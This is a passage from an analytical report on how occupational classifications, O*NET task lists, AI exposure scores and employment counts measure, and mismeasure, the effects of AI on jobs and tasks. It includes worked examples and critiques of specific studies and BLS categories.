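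Title counts will be especially hard to use for AI. The 2026 study by Autor and colleagues has no titles from after the 2018 index. Because "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered in 2000, the study's method would treat someone who took up that title last month as doing work from 2000, however different the job has become. In the 2024 study, new titles appeared mostly where inventions improved or extended what an occupation produces, and inventions that automated its tasks did not lead to new titles. If AI mainly automates an occupation, its entries in the index may hardly change.

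The historical evidence that new work will replace whatever AI takes over is weaker than the 60 percent figure might suggest. Esposito and Zhang divided the labor in titles added between 1990 and 2018 by the losses in occupations that had fallen behind overall employment growth. The ratio was 1.09, so new work roughly matched the losses. Their numerator was an imputed 20.1 percent of 2018 labor, which is more than the 18.3 percent of workers that Autor and colleagues counted directly in titles added since 1970. Substituting the direct count would put the ratio just below one, and excluding titles from the 1970s and 1980s would lower it further. The ratio also depends heavily on the definition of a loss, rising to 2.92 when Esposito and Zhang counted only absolute job losses.

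Late recording can also make a technology look more destructive than it is. Esposito and Zhang simulated an improvement in AI that spreads over seven years and found that paid hours fell by at most 0.23 percent. When they assumed that official figures record new activity one to three years late on average, the measured fall was 0.6 to 1.0 percent, and the measured recovery came up to five years later than the real one. Their delay represents work by founders and freelancers that does not yet appear on a payroll. A missing occupation code causes a different error, because coders still include the worker in total employment but under an existing occupation. Analysts can then see old occupations shrink without seeing the new one grow.

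Harmonization could prolong that problem after 2028. If the next SOC includes an occupation for people who evaluate AI output, researchers who want a continuous series from before ChatGPT's release would probably convert the new data to the 2018 categories. Those workers would then be counted under the old occupations. The agencies could limit this loss of detail by coding the same sample of answers under both lists and publishing the results, as the Census Bureau did for its 1970 and 1980 categories.

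## What do AI exposure scores measure when their task lists are fixed?

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's listed work AI could do or help with. The list usually comes from O\*NET, so the score omits tasks that O\*NET has not added and may include tasks that workers have already automated. Exposure scores are more reliable for ranking occupations than for counting exposed workers. But most of the evidence for stable rankings comes from studies that changed the rater and kept the task list the same.

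### How researchers build a score

Researchers rate each task, weight the ratings and add them up. The most widely used ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a study that Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors first released in 2023. They asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if a model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, combine ratings on this scale into an occupation's score:

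E = Σ(π × β)

Here β is a task's rating, π is its share of the occupation's work, and Σ is the sum over all listed tasks. The shares add up to one. If workers spend half their time on tasks rated 1 and half on tasks rated 0, their occupation scores 0.5, which does not mean AI will eliminate half the jobs.

O\*NET does not publish the share of time workers spend on each task, so researchers have to choose weights. Eloundou and her co-authors gave tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses O\*NET's importance ratings. Neither choice measures time. For example, barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilizing instruments as highly important, but they probably spend much longer cutting hair.

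Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, derive the shares from O\*NET's frequency data. They convert each worker's answer about how often a task comes up into a number of times a year:

| Answer | Times a year |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| Yearly or less | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 |
| More than monthly | 24 |
| More than weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times a day | 780 |
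| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

They average these numbers across the workers surveyed in the occupation, then divide each task's average by the sum of the averages for all the occupation's tasks. If a task occurs 260 times a year and all the tasks together occur 1,300 times, the task's share is 20 percent.

This method produced shares for 11,775 tasks in 661 occupations. On average, the most frequent task makes up about 12 percent of an occupation's work and the top three make up 31 percent. Changing the most frequent task's rating from 1 to 0 would therefore lower a typical occupation's score by about 0.12.

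### One occupation, two task lists

Suppose that the claims adjusters at the insurer where Ruth works are typical of their occupation. They have four tasks on the old list. A language model then takes over most of the letter writing, and the revised list adds a fifth task, checking the model's drafts. The numbers are invented, but the weights follow Bouquet and Sheffi's method.

| Task | AI rating | Times a year, old list | Share, old list | Times a year, revised list | Share, revised list |
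|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | 1 | 780 | 40.5% | 104 | 5.1% |
| Decide claims | 0.5 | 780 | 40.5% | 780 | 38.5% |
| Negotiate settlements | 0 | 260 | 13.5% | 260 | 12.8% |
| Inspect damaged property | 0 | 104 | 5.4% | 104 | 5.1% |
| Check drafts from the model | 0 | Not listed | None | 780 | 38.5% |

- Old list: (1 × 0.405) + (0.5 × 0.405) = 0.61
- Revised list: (1 × 0.051) + (0.5 × 0.385) = 0.24

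If bookkeepers score 0.50 in both calculations, adjusters go from ranking above them to ranking below them. AI is the same in both, and the four original tasks keep their ratings. The adjusters' score falls because AI has already taken over much of their most exposed task.

The revised score depends heavily on the new task's rating. If AI could halve the checking time with extra software, the score would be 0.44. If AI could do so without it, the score would be 0.63, slightly higher than before. Revising a task list can therefore raise or lower an occupation's score.

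Updating the frequencies without adding the new task would give a score of 0.40. The shares must add up to one, so the formula spreads the checking time across the four listed tasks. This treats unlisted work as if it were as exposed as listed work.

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in Britain, where a national survey asks workers about 44 general activities that cover only about a third of working hours. The researchers checked how well their exposure scores distinguished workers who reported using AI from those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard method, which spreads the missing time across the listed activities, scored 0.72. Treating all the missing time as unexposed lowered this to 0.66, and treating it as fully exposed lowered it to 0.52. Spreading the missing time worked better than either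 extreme, but the test does not show whether it works for tasks that AI has created.

### How much the weights matter

Frequency is also an imperfect measure of the time spent on a task, because a phone call is much shorter than a data analysis. Bouquet and Sheffi assume that all tasks in an occupation take the same amount of time per occurrence. When they doubled the assumed length of non-routine tasks, their original shares still explained 86 percent of the variation in the new ones. When they made it five times as long, the original shares explained 56 percent.

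Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, tried to estimate the missing durations. They used a language model to compare every pair of tasks in an occupation by which takes longer to do once. They then calculated durations that fitted the resulting order, O\*NET's frequencies and a seven-hour working day. Ranking tasks by frequency alone correlated significantly with estimated time in only 131 of 876 occupations, and the average correlation in those was negative.

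These results cast doubt on frequency weights, especially for jobs with rare but long tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the model's order against the judgments of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations and found moderate agreement, but they did not time anyone at work.

Using their time weights replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, although the task list and the AI ratings stayed the same. Nine of the 11 that dropped out were clerical or customer service occupations, and the replacements included actuaries and economists. Highly exposed tasks make up 37 percent of actuaries' tasks but 89 percent of their time. For massage therapists, whose exposed tasks include keeping treatment records, the figures are 44 percent of tasks and 16 percent of time. The 25 least exposed occupations stayed the same.

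### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a grouping of occupations by AI exposure, to accompany its 2025–35 employment projections and help people plan careers. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five outside sources. Three are theoretical: the Eloundou ratings, a similar set by Eisfeldt and others, and an older measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The other two use records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

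| Source | What it measures | O\*NET content | Date of AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and others | Whether 10 uses of AI relate to abilities needed at work, according to survey respondents | Abilities | 2020 |
| Eloundou and others | Whether a language model could halve task time, according to experts and GPT-4 | Tasks | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and others | The same question, answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Tasks | 2023 |
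| Anthropic | Claude use matched to tasks | Tasks | 2025 for use, 2023 for task ratings |
| Microsoft | Copilot use matched to work activities | Work activities | Mostly 2024 |

BLS combines them in five steps:

1. It matches each source's scores to the 831 detailed occupations in its projections.
2. It converts each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. Eloundou and her co-authors published six versions of their measure, so BLS ranks occupations on each version and takes the median.
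3. It estimates missing ranks from the other sources and the occupation's major group. Of 4,155 possible values (831 occupations times five sources), BLS imputed 211 in this way, for 75 occupations.
4. It takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, the median of the two ranks based on AI use.
5. A clustering algorithm uses the two medians to sort occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high.

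If adjusters rank at 0.70, 0.84 and 0.88 on the three theoretical measures and at 0.60 and 0.80 on the other two, their medians are 0.84 and 0.70. One bad source has a limited effect on the median of three, which doesn't depend on how far away the lowest and highest values are. The median of two is the average of the two ranks, so an error in either the Anthropic or the Microsoft rank shifts it by half the error.

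Only 5 percent of all values are imputed, but the 75 affected occupations lack an average of almost three of their five ranks, so their categories are based mostly on estimates. The age of the occupation codes can also affect the scores. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) had to use a crosswalk to convert the Felten scores from the 2010 SOC to the 2018 list, so an occupation that became separate in 2018 may have the score of the category it came from.

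The five sources are less independent than they look. Eisfeldt and co-authors applied the Eloundou rating rules with a different model, and Anthropic uses the Eloundou ratings to decide which tasks can count. All five sources draw on O\*NET, so taking medians cannot remove an error caused by O\*NET's descriptions.

BLS acknowledges many of the limits. The theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, and the records of AI use may overrepresent early adopters. Most of the sources leave out image and video generation. All five treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, so they miss cases where one remaining human task delays the rest. BLS also warns that an exposure category does not forecast jobs or wages, or show whether AI would replace workers or assist them.

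The paper's list of limitations does not mention the age of O\*NET's task descriptions, at least half of which have ratings from before ChatGPT's release. Its table of sources dates the occupational data to between 2020 and 2024, but those are the years the data were used, and the workers' answers behind them can be much older.

Percentile ranks also hide general progress. If AI became equally more useful in every occupation, all the scores would rise but no rank would change. The categories could still help someone choose between two careers, but they cannot show how quickly AI is spreading through the economy.

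### How a conversation becomes a task

Anthropic and Microsoft both use language models to match conversations to O\*NET. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, describes Anthropic's original method. Claude first decides whether a conversation might involve an occupational task and drops it if not. It then takes each remaining conversation down a tree of 12 broad groups, 474 narrower ones and almost 20,000 O\*NET tasks, choosing the most appropriate option at each level.

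Suppose Ruth asks Claude to check a letter against her checklist, and O\*NET has no task for reviewing AI drafts. The conversation drops out of the data if Claude judges that it is not occupational. Otherwise it probably falls under the nearest listed task, such as proofreading, and raises proofreaders' measured AI use. Either way, the data don't show a new task for adjusters.

Handa and colleagues checked 150 matches by hand and judged 86 percent acceptable at the level of individual tasks. That is reasonable given the number of possible labels, but the nearest match can be acceptable even when the real task is missing from the list. The researchers note that O\*NET is static and cannot capture new tasks that AI creates. A match also doesn't show the user's occupation, since a question about diet may come from a dietitian or from someone trying to lose weight.

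Anthropic turned such matches into an observed exposure score in March 2026. A task counts only if it appears often enough in work-related use and has an Eloundou rating of at least 0.5. Fully automated use receives full weight, and use that assists a person receives half. Anthropic then averages across tasks, weighting each by Claude's estimate of the share of time workers spend on it. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) criticizes this last step for adding another opaque judgment by a model.

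Observed exposure measures current use, but the rating it requires rests on assumptions from 2023. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) reports that the 2023 rules for direct exposure assumed a model that could read at most 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. A task rated 0 under those rules adds nothing to observed exposure, however often people now use Claude for it. The loss has been small so far, because such tasks account for only 3 percent of Claude use, but it could grow as AI becomes useful for work that the 2023 raters ruled out.

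About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero. A zero means their tasks rarely appeared in Claude's data. These workers may use other AI products, or use Claude for work that O\*NET lists under another occupation.

Microsoft's method allows several matches, or none. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used 200,000 Copilot conversations from January to September 2024. A language model summarized what the user wanted and what the AI did, then compared each summary with O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which apply across occupations. A typical conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's side. An occupation's score on either side is:

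a = Σ(c × s × w)

The sum covers each of the occupation's activities that makes up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use. For each activity, c is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task, s is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w is the activity's weight in the occupation. The final score averages the two sides.

Broad activities make unfamiliar work easier to classify. Ruth's request might match a general activity such as checking documents for accuracy, even if no task mentions AI. But the match raises the adjusters' score only if O\*NET already links that activity to one of their listed tasks. Otherwise, it raises the scores of other occupations that are linked to the activity. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that O\*NET may lag behind current work.

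The boundaries between activities are also unclear. Two people labeling the same conversations agreed at about 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with people at about 0.40.

### How far the measures agree

Measures built for generative AI rank occupations fairly similarly. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

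| Comparison | Correlation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Eloundou scores | 0.73, weighted by employment | Tomlinson and colleagues |
| Anthropic and Eloundou scores | 0.64 for scores, 0.70 for ranks | Mouchel and colleagues |
| British scores and other generative AI measures | 0.75 to 0.80 for ranks | Henseke and colleagues |
| British scores and a well-known 2017 measure of automation risk | −0.58 for ranks | Henseke and colleagues |

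The Anthropic and Eloundou scores agree partly because Anthropic counts only tasks that qualify under the Eloundou ratings. The negative correlation in the last row is to be expected, because the older measure covers earlier kinds of automation, which affected different jobs.

Estimates of how many workers are exposed to AI vary widely with the language model used to rate tasks. Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate the same tasks under the same rules. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs with exposure scores above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent.

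Mouchel and colleagues found a similar problem in the United States with tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. Using the 2023 Eloundou ratings, they counted 5.5 million workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 when these tasks received no credit, 36.2 million with the usual half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. The right amount of credit depends on whether the user wants to measure what AI can do now or what it might do once companies build the software, so data can't settle it. A headline about "exposed workers" should state how much credit it gives these tasks.

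### Are the rankings good enough?

The best defence of these scores is that many uses need only a ranking. A career adviser may want to know whether paralegals are more exposed than electricians, and an economist may want to compare the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed. BLS publishes relative categories, which avoids most of the disagreement about levels of exposure.

Some evidence from Britain supports this defence. Reported use of AI at work there has followed the exposure ranking. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, predicted use rose from 31 to 47 percent among the most exposed fifth of workers and did not rise among the least exposed fifth.

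Henseke and colleagues also compared answers to the same task questions in 2017 and 2023–24. The average worker's exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points, almost entirely because more people worked in exposed occupations rather than because the mix of tasks within occupations changed. This differs from the US finding that most change happens within occupations. Part of the reason for the difference is that changes in different tasks can cancel out in a single score.

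If the overall exposure of task lists changed this little, using old lists would do little harm to the rankings. But the survey ended in mid-2024 and used the same 44 general activities throughout. Its answers, like O\*NET's importance ratings, can also stay the same after a task is automated.

Rankings are also less reliable among office jobs, where people are most likely to need them. Much of the overall agreement comes from separating physical work from desk work, which is easy. Mouchel and colleagues found that, among tasks the 2023 ratings marked as feasible for AI, the ratings were barely better than chance at predicting which ones people used Claude for.

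Their own index, built with newer models and rules, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the Eloundou scores across occupations. But the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. Someone deciding whether to train as a court reporter therefore can't rely on the high overall correlation. The correlation also fell to 0.54 when tasks that need extra software received no credit.

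None of these comparisons tests what happens when the task list itself changes. O\*NET's August 2026 release, with new task ratings for 205 occupations, offers a way to do so:

1. Have several language models rate every task on the old and new lists, using the same rules.
2. Calculate each occupation's score from both lists with the same weighting method.
3. Count how many occupations would move to a different BLS category.
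4. Compare that number with how many move when only the language model changes.

If new task lists moved no more occupations to a different category than a change of model does, the defence would be much stronger. If they moved many more, particularly among office jobs, BLS would have reason to publish the age of each occupation's task data beside its category. The test would be cheap, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid $250 to have their model compare tasks across 876 occupations.

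A small change in the rankings could also mean that the new O\*NET lists miss the same AI-related work as the old ones. To test this, researchers could ask workers in perhaps 20 heavily exposed occupations to record their tasks for a week, including those they hand to AI or check after AI has done them. They could then add the missing tasks and calculate the rankings a third time.

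## Can employment counts by occupation show that AI has moved tasks?

Employment counts can show that an occupation is shrinking, but not, on their own, that AI has taken over or moved its tasks. The same change in people's work can leave a count unchanged or cut it by more than a third, depending on job titles. Recent US data show weak employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations and losses in several office jobs, but they are better evidence of who has a job than of what people do in it.

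### What each kind of move leaves in the counts

When a machine takes over a task, the number of people employed in the occupation changes only once the employer changes its staffing, which can be slow. Suppose an insurer needs 10 percent fewer claims adjusters, and 10 percent of them leave each year. If it replaces half of those who leave, the number of adjusters takes about two years to fall by 10 percent.

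When a task moves from one occupation to another, the second may absorb it without hiring anyone. Its employment count then won't rise as a result of the move, even if the first occupation's count falls.

Work that moves off payrolls is even harder to track. Esposito and Zhang report that the number of US businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, or 5.1 percent, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and the count does not link them to AI. But contractors do some AI work, and Esposito and Zhang cite press reports that one supplier of training data pays about 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. Household surveys may record these people under many different occupations.

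### When managers do their own drafting

Suppose a company has 100 managers and 200 administrative assistants, all working 40 hours a week. Each assistant spends 20 of those hours drafting documents, so together they spend 4,000 hours a week on drafting. The company then gives everyone an AI system. Managers start writing their own drafts, which takes each of them six hours a week, and the assistants' total drafting time falls to 1,000 hours a week.

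The assistants have lost 3,000 hours of drafting. Of these, 600 have gone to managers and AI has saved the other 2,400. The lost hours are equal to 75 full-time jobs, and the company can respond in at least three ways:

| | Before AI | Same staff and titles | 75 assistants become project coordinators | 75 assistants leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Assistants | 200 | 200 | 125 | 125 |
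| Project coordinators | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| All staff | 300 | 300 | 300 | 225 |
| Assistants' drafting hours | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Managers' drafting hours | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

If the company keeps everyone and spreads 3,000 hours of project coordination among the assistants, the counts do not change. If it gathers the same coordination into 75 jobs with a new title, the number of assistants falls by 37.5 percent, although the staff as a whole do the same work as before. The number falls by the same amount if the company lets 75 assistants go. An analyst who looks only at assistants can't tell the last two cases apart. The company's total employment falls only in the third case, but in national figures other employers' hiring could hide that drop.

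The count also depends on the rule that a mixed job takes the code of its most skilled part. If all the assistants keep their titles and each now spends 15 hours a week on coordination, a coder who considers that the more skilled work could classify all 200 as project management specialists. The official count for the same hours of work could therefore be 200 assistants, 125 or none.

### Are tasks crossing between occupations?

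*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a study by OpenAI, gives some evidence that tasks have begun to move. The researchers analyzed more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight fields, including sales, design, law and engineering. They took each user's occupation from the role given in a ChatGPT Business account. A model matched each message to one work activity in O\*NET, and the researchers compared that activity with the ones O\*NET links to the user's occupation.

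The study classed 61.5 percent of messages as generic work, such as writing emails, that is common to most occupations. Another 21.8 percent fell within the user's own occupation, and 16.8 percent belonged to a different one. Excluding generic work, 43.5 percent of messages involved another occupation's work. That share ranged from 28 to 77 percent across the eight fields and was highest for customer service staff.

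Marketing and engineering tasks moved most often to workers in other fields, making up 8.9 and 7.4 percent of those workers' messages, compared with 1.7 percent for design tasks. For example, a salesperson who once sent customer data to an analyst may now explore it alone. Both people keep their occupation codes, and the number of analysts falls only if employers need fewer of them. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) notes that such changes could reshape hiring long before official statistics reflect them.

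The 43.5 percent figure covers messages, not hours, and excludes most of the messages in the sample, so it does not mean that workers spend nearly half their time on other people's jobs. People may also ask for help mainly with unfamiliar tasks, which would make their AI use look more varied than their work. Chin and Richmond do not know whether anyone used the output, or what the same people would have done without AI. For example, a small-business salesperson may have been writing her own advertisements for years before she used AI.

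The study can count a task as borrowed when it has become normal in an occupation but is missing from O\*NET's outdated list. So the results are good evidence that people use AI across the old boundaries, but they do not show how far AI has moved those boundaries. Repeating the study with the same users and asking who did each task a year earlier would come much closer to showing this.

Among users with typical message volumes, 18.9 percent of messages crossed occupations in workspaces of two to five people, compared with 16.3 percent in those with more than 100. This pattern does fit the idea that AI is replacing help from colleagues, because small firms have fewer specialists to ask. But the difference is modest, and the heaviest users showed no steady pattern.

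### Programmers and software developers

Lost work is hard to separate from relabeled work, as two neighboring occupation codes illustrate. Computer programmers (15-1251) write and test code from specifications drawn up by developers or others, according to the official definition reproduced in World of Taxonomy's *Standard Occupational Classification 2018*. Software developers (15-1252) design the software and often write it as well. If AI writes more of the code from a specification, the person still responsible for that code may look more like a developer.

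The number of programmers has fallen while the number of developers has risen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 121,200 programmers in 2024, and its latest projections table lists 110,800 for 2025, a fall of 8.6 percent. The same table lists 1,717,800 developers for 2025. The bureau's projected growth from 2024 implies about 1,694,000 developers in 2024, so their number rose by roughly 24,000. These figures come from two editions of the projections, so revisions may account for some of the change.

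Adding the counts for these occupational codes together removes any effect of moves between them. The combined total rose by about 13,000, or 0.7 percent. Relabeling could therefore account for the whole loss of 10,400 programmers, but employers could also have dismissed 10,400 programmers and hired 24,000 different people as developers. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would have to follow individual workers and compare their duties before and after their occupational code changed.

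Programmer employment also began falling long before generative AI. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the household survey, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 485,000 in 2007. A federal career profile, *Computer Software Engineers and Computer Programmers*, projected that employment of programmers would fall and employment of software engineers would grow quickly between 2008 and 2018. An analyst who looked only at data from 2022 onward could mistake a continuing trend for an effect of ChatGPT.

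Even the current number of programmers is uncertain. Fortune (2025) put it at about half of a peak of more than 700,000, or roughly 350,000. That is almost three times the bureau's figure for 2024, and the gap between the two figures is more than 20 times the latest annual fall. The figures most likely differ because people describe their jobs differently than their employers do.

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) avoids much of this problem by combining the occupations that involve the most programming into one group. Crane and Soto had to add developers by hand because O\*NET has no programming skill rating for them and its task list makes them look as if they write little code. Developers describe themselves as hands-on coders.

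After accounting for how the industries that employ coders fared, Crane and Soto found that the group's annual employment growth was about 3 percentage points lower after ChatGPT's release than before. Coder employment was still growing. Relabeling programmers as developers cannot explain the slowdown, because the group includes both. Some of the slowdown could be due to coders moving to jobs outside the group, or to other changes that began around the end of 2022. The slowdown is stronger evidence of weaker demand for coders than the fall in programmer employment alone, but it doesn't show which of their tasks AI now does.

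### What the study of young workers can support

The most widely discussed employment evidence uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by their AI exposure scores.

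Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 percent. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more of them left.

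A coding problem would probably not produce this result. If the payroll company had begun to classify customer service jobs differently, the change should have affected workers of all ages. The study also uses the same 2010 occupation codes throughout, so it has no series break. Workers moving between exposure groups did not explain the gap either.

The codes still limit what the study can show. The 2010 list has no separate occupation for data scientists or AI engineers. Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of the sample, and the researchers fill in missing codes where they can from the same worker's earlier or later records. Filling them in could hide some changes of occupation, although it hardly affects the main results. If firms replaced junior analyst jobs with entry-level jobs under new titles, some of those hires could fall into a less exposed group. The study would then overstate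 the loss of opportunities for young people.

Other possible causes of the fall in employment are a more serious problem than occupational coding. In a related analysis, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. Allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut the difference to 9 points. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work cut it to 8 points, which is no longer clearly different from zero. AI may affect graduates' jobs more because it is good at the written knowledge that colleges teach, but graduates could also have struggled for other reasons.

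The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, traces most of that difference to education, health care and public administration. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (2026), a separate Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study by Atkinson and Yamco, also finds some correlation between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. The evidence that young people are having more trouble entering exposed occupations is fairly good. Payroll counts can't show whether AI took over the tasks that beginners used to do or whether their senior colleagues now do those tasks with AI.

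### The 18 occupations flagged by the government

In November 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations that it could reasonably expect AI to affect. Together they have about 10 million jobs. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, their employment fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. The bureau published its list before these figures existed, so it could not have based its choices on that year's losses.

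Employment changes varied widely within the group. Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, more than six times the net loss for the whole group. Employment of medical secretaries and assistants grew quickly along with health care. Total employment in the other 17 occupations, including customer service representatives, fell by 1.6 percent, for the second year in a row.

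Leaving medical secretaries out of the figure could make a change of code look like a job loss. General secretaries are also among the 18, and lost 31,030 jobs. If clinics gave some of them more medical duties and coders moved them to the medical category, a figure without that category would count them as lost jobs. Keeping both kinds of secretary in the group would cancel this error. An analyst could report the two together, then show separately how much employment in health care grew, since the health care boom has little to do with AI.

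A single year's change is also a weak test because the May 2024 and May 2025 estimates share four of their six half-yearly survey panels, so much of the data on each occupation is the same in both. The bureau warned that its list was neither exhaustive nor definitive. The figures are a reason to look closely at customer service, where the loss is large and AI has an obvious use, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how many jobs AI has removed.

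### Indexes of occupational churn

Another approach is to measure how much the whole mix of occupations has changed. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, call this churn and calculate it as:

C = Σ|s₁ − s₀|

Here s₀ and s₁ are an occupation group's share of employment at the start and end of a period. The vertical bars give the size of each change, regardless of direction, and Σ adds the changes across all groups. Sales, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to the total. Business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which adds 1.4. Half of the total is the share of workers who would have to change groups to turn the starting mix of occupations into the final one.

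Deming and colleagues used about 20 broad occupational groups and found that, since 1880, the occupational mix was most volatile from 1940 to 1970 and least volatile from 1990 to 2017. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, have taken a similar approach to AI. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they report that the occupational mix changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed steady. Fortune (2026) reports that the lab still saw stability across the economy by early 2026.

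At the company with 300 employees, the churn index is zero when the assistants keep their titles, even though they no longer do 3,000 hours of drafting. It is 22 points when 75 assistants leave and 50 points when 75 become project coordinators. In the last case nobody loses a job, and the work has changed only as much as it did when the assistants kept their titles.

Broad groups also hide moves between similar occupations. Programmers and developers belong to the same major group, so an index with 20 groups would not change if every programmer became a developer. Finer categories would show the move but would also pick up more sampling noise and more errors in classifying jobs.

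The Yale results are consistent with the findings on young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment among that exposed group amounts to at most 0.6 percent of all employment in the sample. A change that small could easily fail to show up in an economy-wide index, and the Yale researchers say that their method would detect only broad disruption. The index is good evidence against mass displacement across occupations up to 2025, but it is poor evidence that AI has not changed the content of work.

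### Do losses appear before gains?

Esposito and Zhang argue that official figures record AI's job losses early and its job gains late. An established company already has customers and staff, so it can use AI to save labor as soon as the system works. A new business must first develop a product and find buyers, and its founder may work alone for some time before hiring.

This argument combines the claim that the gains come later with the claim that they already exist but official figures miss them. The two claims need different evidence.

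For the first claim, Esposito and Zhang compared 84 US industries from 1978 to 1998 by how much their occupations were exposed to automation patents. They separated firms that existed before 1977 from those that arrived later, and measured job changes as a percentage of each industry's 1978 employment. The table shows the difference in job changes associated with one standard deviation more exposure, a typical gap between industries. Standard errors, in brackets, indicate the uncertainty.

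| By year | Older firms | Newer firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −4.95 points (1.84) | +0.82 points (1.28) |
| 1998 | −9.39 points (6.57) | +5.94 points (7.17) |

The data clearly show early losses at older firms. Later gains at newer firms are plausible, but the data don't establish them because the standard error is larger than the estimate.

The same comparison for AI has so far found that more exposed industries had no clear increase in job losses at existing workplaces and no greater job gains from new ones. Across 72 industries from late 2022 to early 2026, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 1.1 points more job loss at existing workplaces, but the standard error was 1.9, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that, at this stage, these results are consistent with either a slow effect or no effect.

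The second claim holds for founders and freelancers, whom payroll figures omit. It is weaker for employees, because surveys count them on schedule even when their new work has no code of its own. For instance, employment in the residual category Computer Occupations, All Other grew by 5 percent in a year, from 416,320 in the bureau's May 2022 figures. Some of that growth may come from AI work.

When the assistants kept their titles, the counts missed both the drafting work they lost and the coordination work they gained. Losses are easier to see than gains when employers cut jobs in a well-defined occupation and the new jobs are spread across many others. That probably describes customer service today better than programming, where the growing occupation has its own occupational code and is far larger than the shrinking one.

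### How small coding errors become large changes

A low rate of classification errors can greatly distort the count for a small occupation that resembles a large one. There are more than 15 developers for every programmer, so misclassifying 1 percent of developers as programmers adds about 17,000 people to an occupation of 110,800. If that error rate then falls by 0.6 percentage points, perhaps because more people call themselves developers, the count of programmers falls by about 10,000 without anyone changing jobs. A drop that size would account for almost the whole decline between 2024 and 2025, but it would change the count of developers by only about 0.6 percent.

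Coding errors that stay constant instead make real moves between occupations look smaller. Suppose coders confuse two occupations 10 percent of the time in each direction, and 1,000 people move from one to the other. Coders would put 100 of them in the new occupation before the move and 900 after it, so the counts would show a move of only 800.

Coding errors also affect studies that follow individuals. With the same 10 percent error rate, someone whose job never changes has an 18 percent chance of receiving different codes in two independent surveys. A study looking for programmers who became developers would therefore count many whose jobs had not changed. Researchers would need to reread the job descriptions of those who appeared to switch, or ask them whether their duties had changed.

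### The break in 2028

The next occupation list will interrupt these series while AI use is still spreading. If the employer survey follows the same timetable as in its last changeover, its first estimates based entirely on the new list will come out in 2032. The two household surveys may again use different lists for a while.

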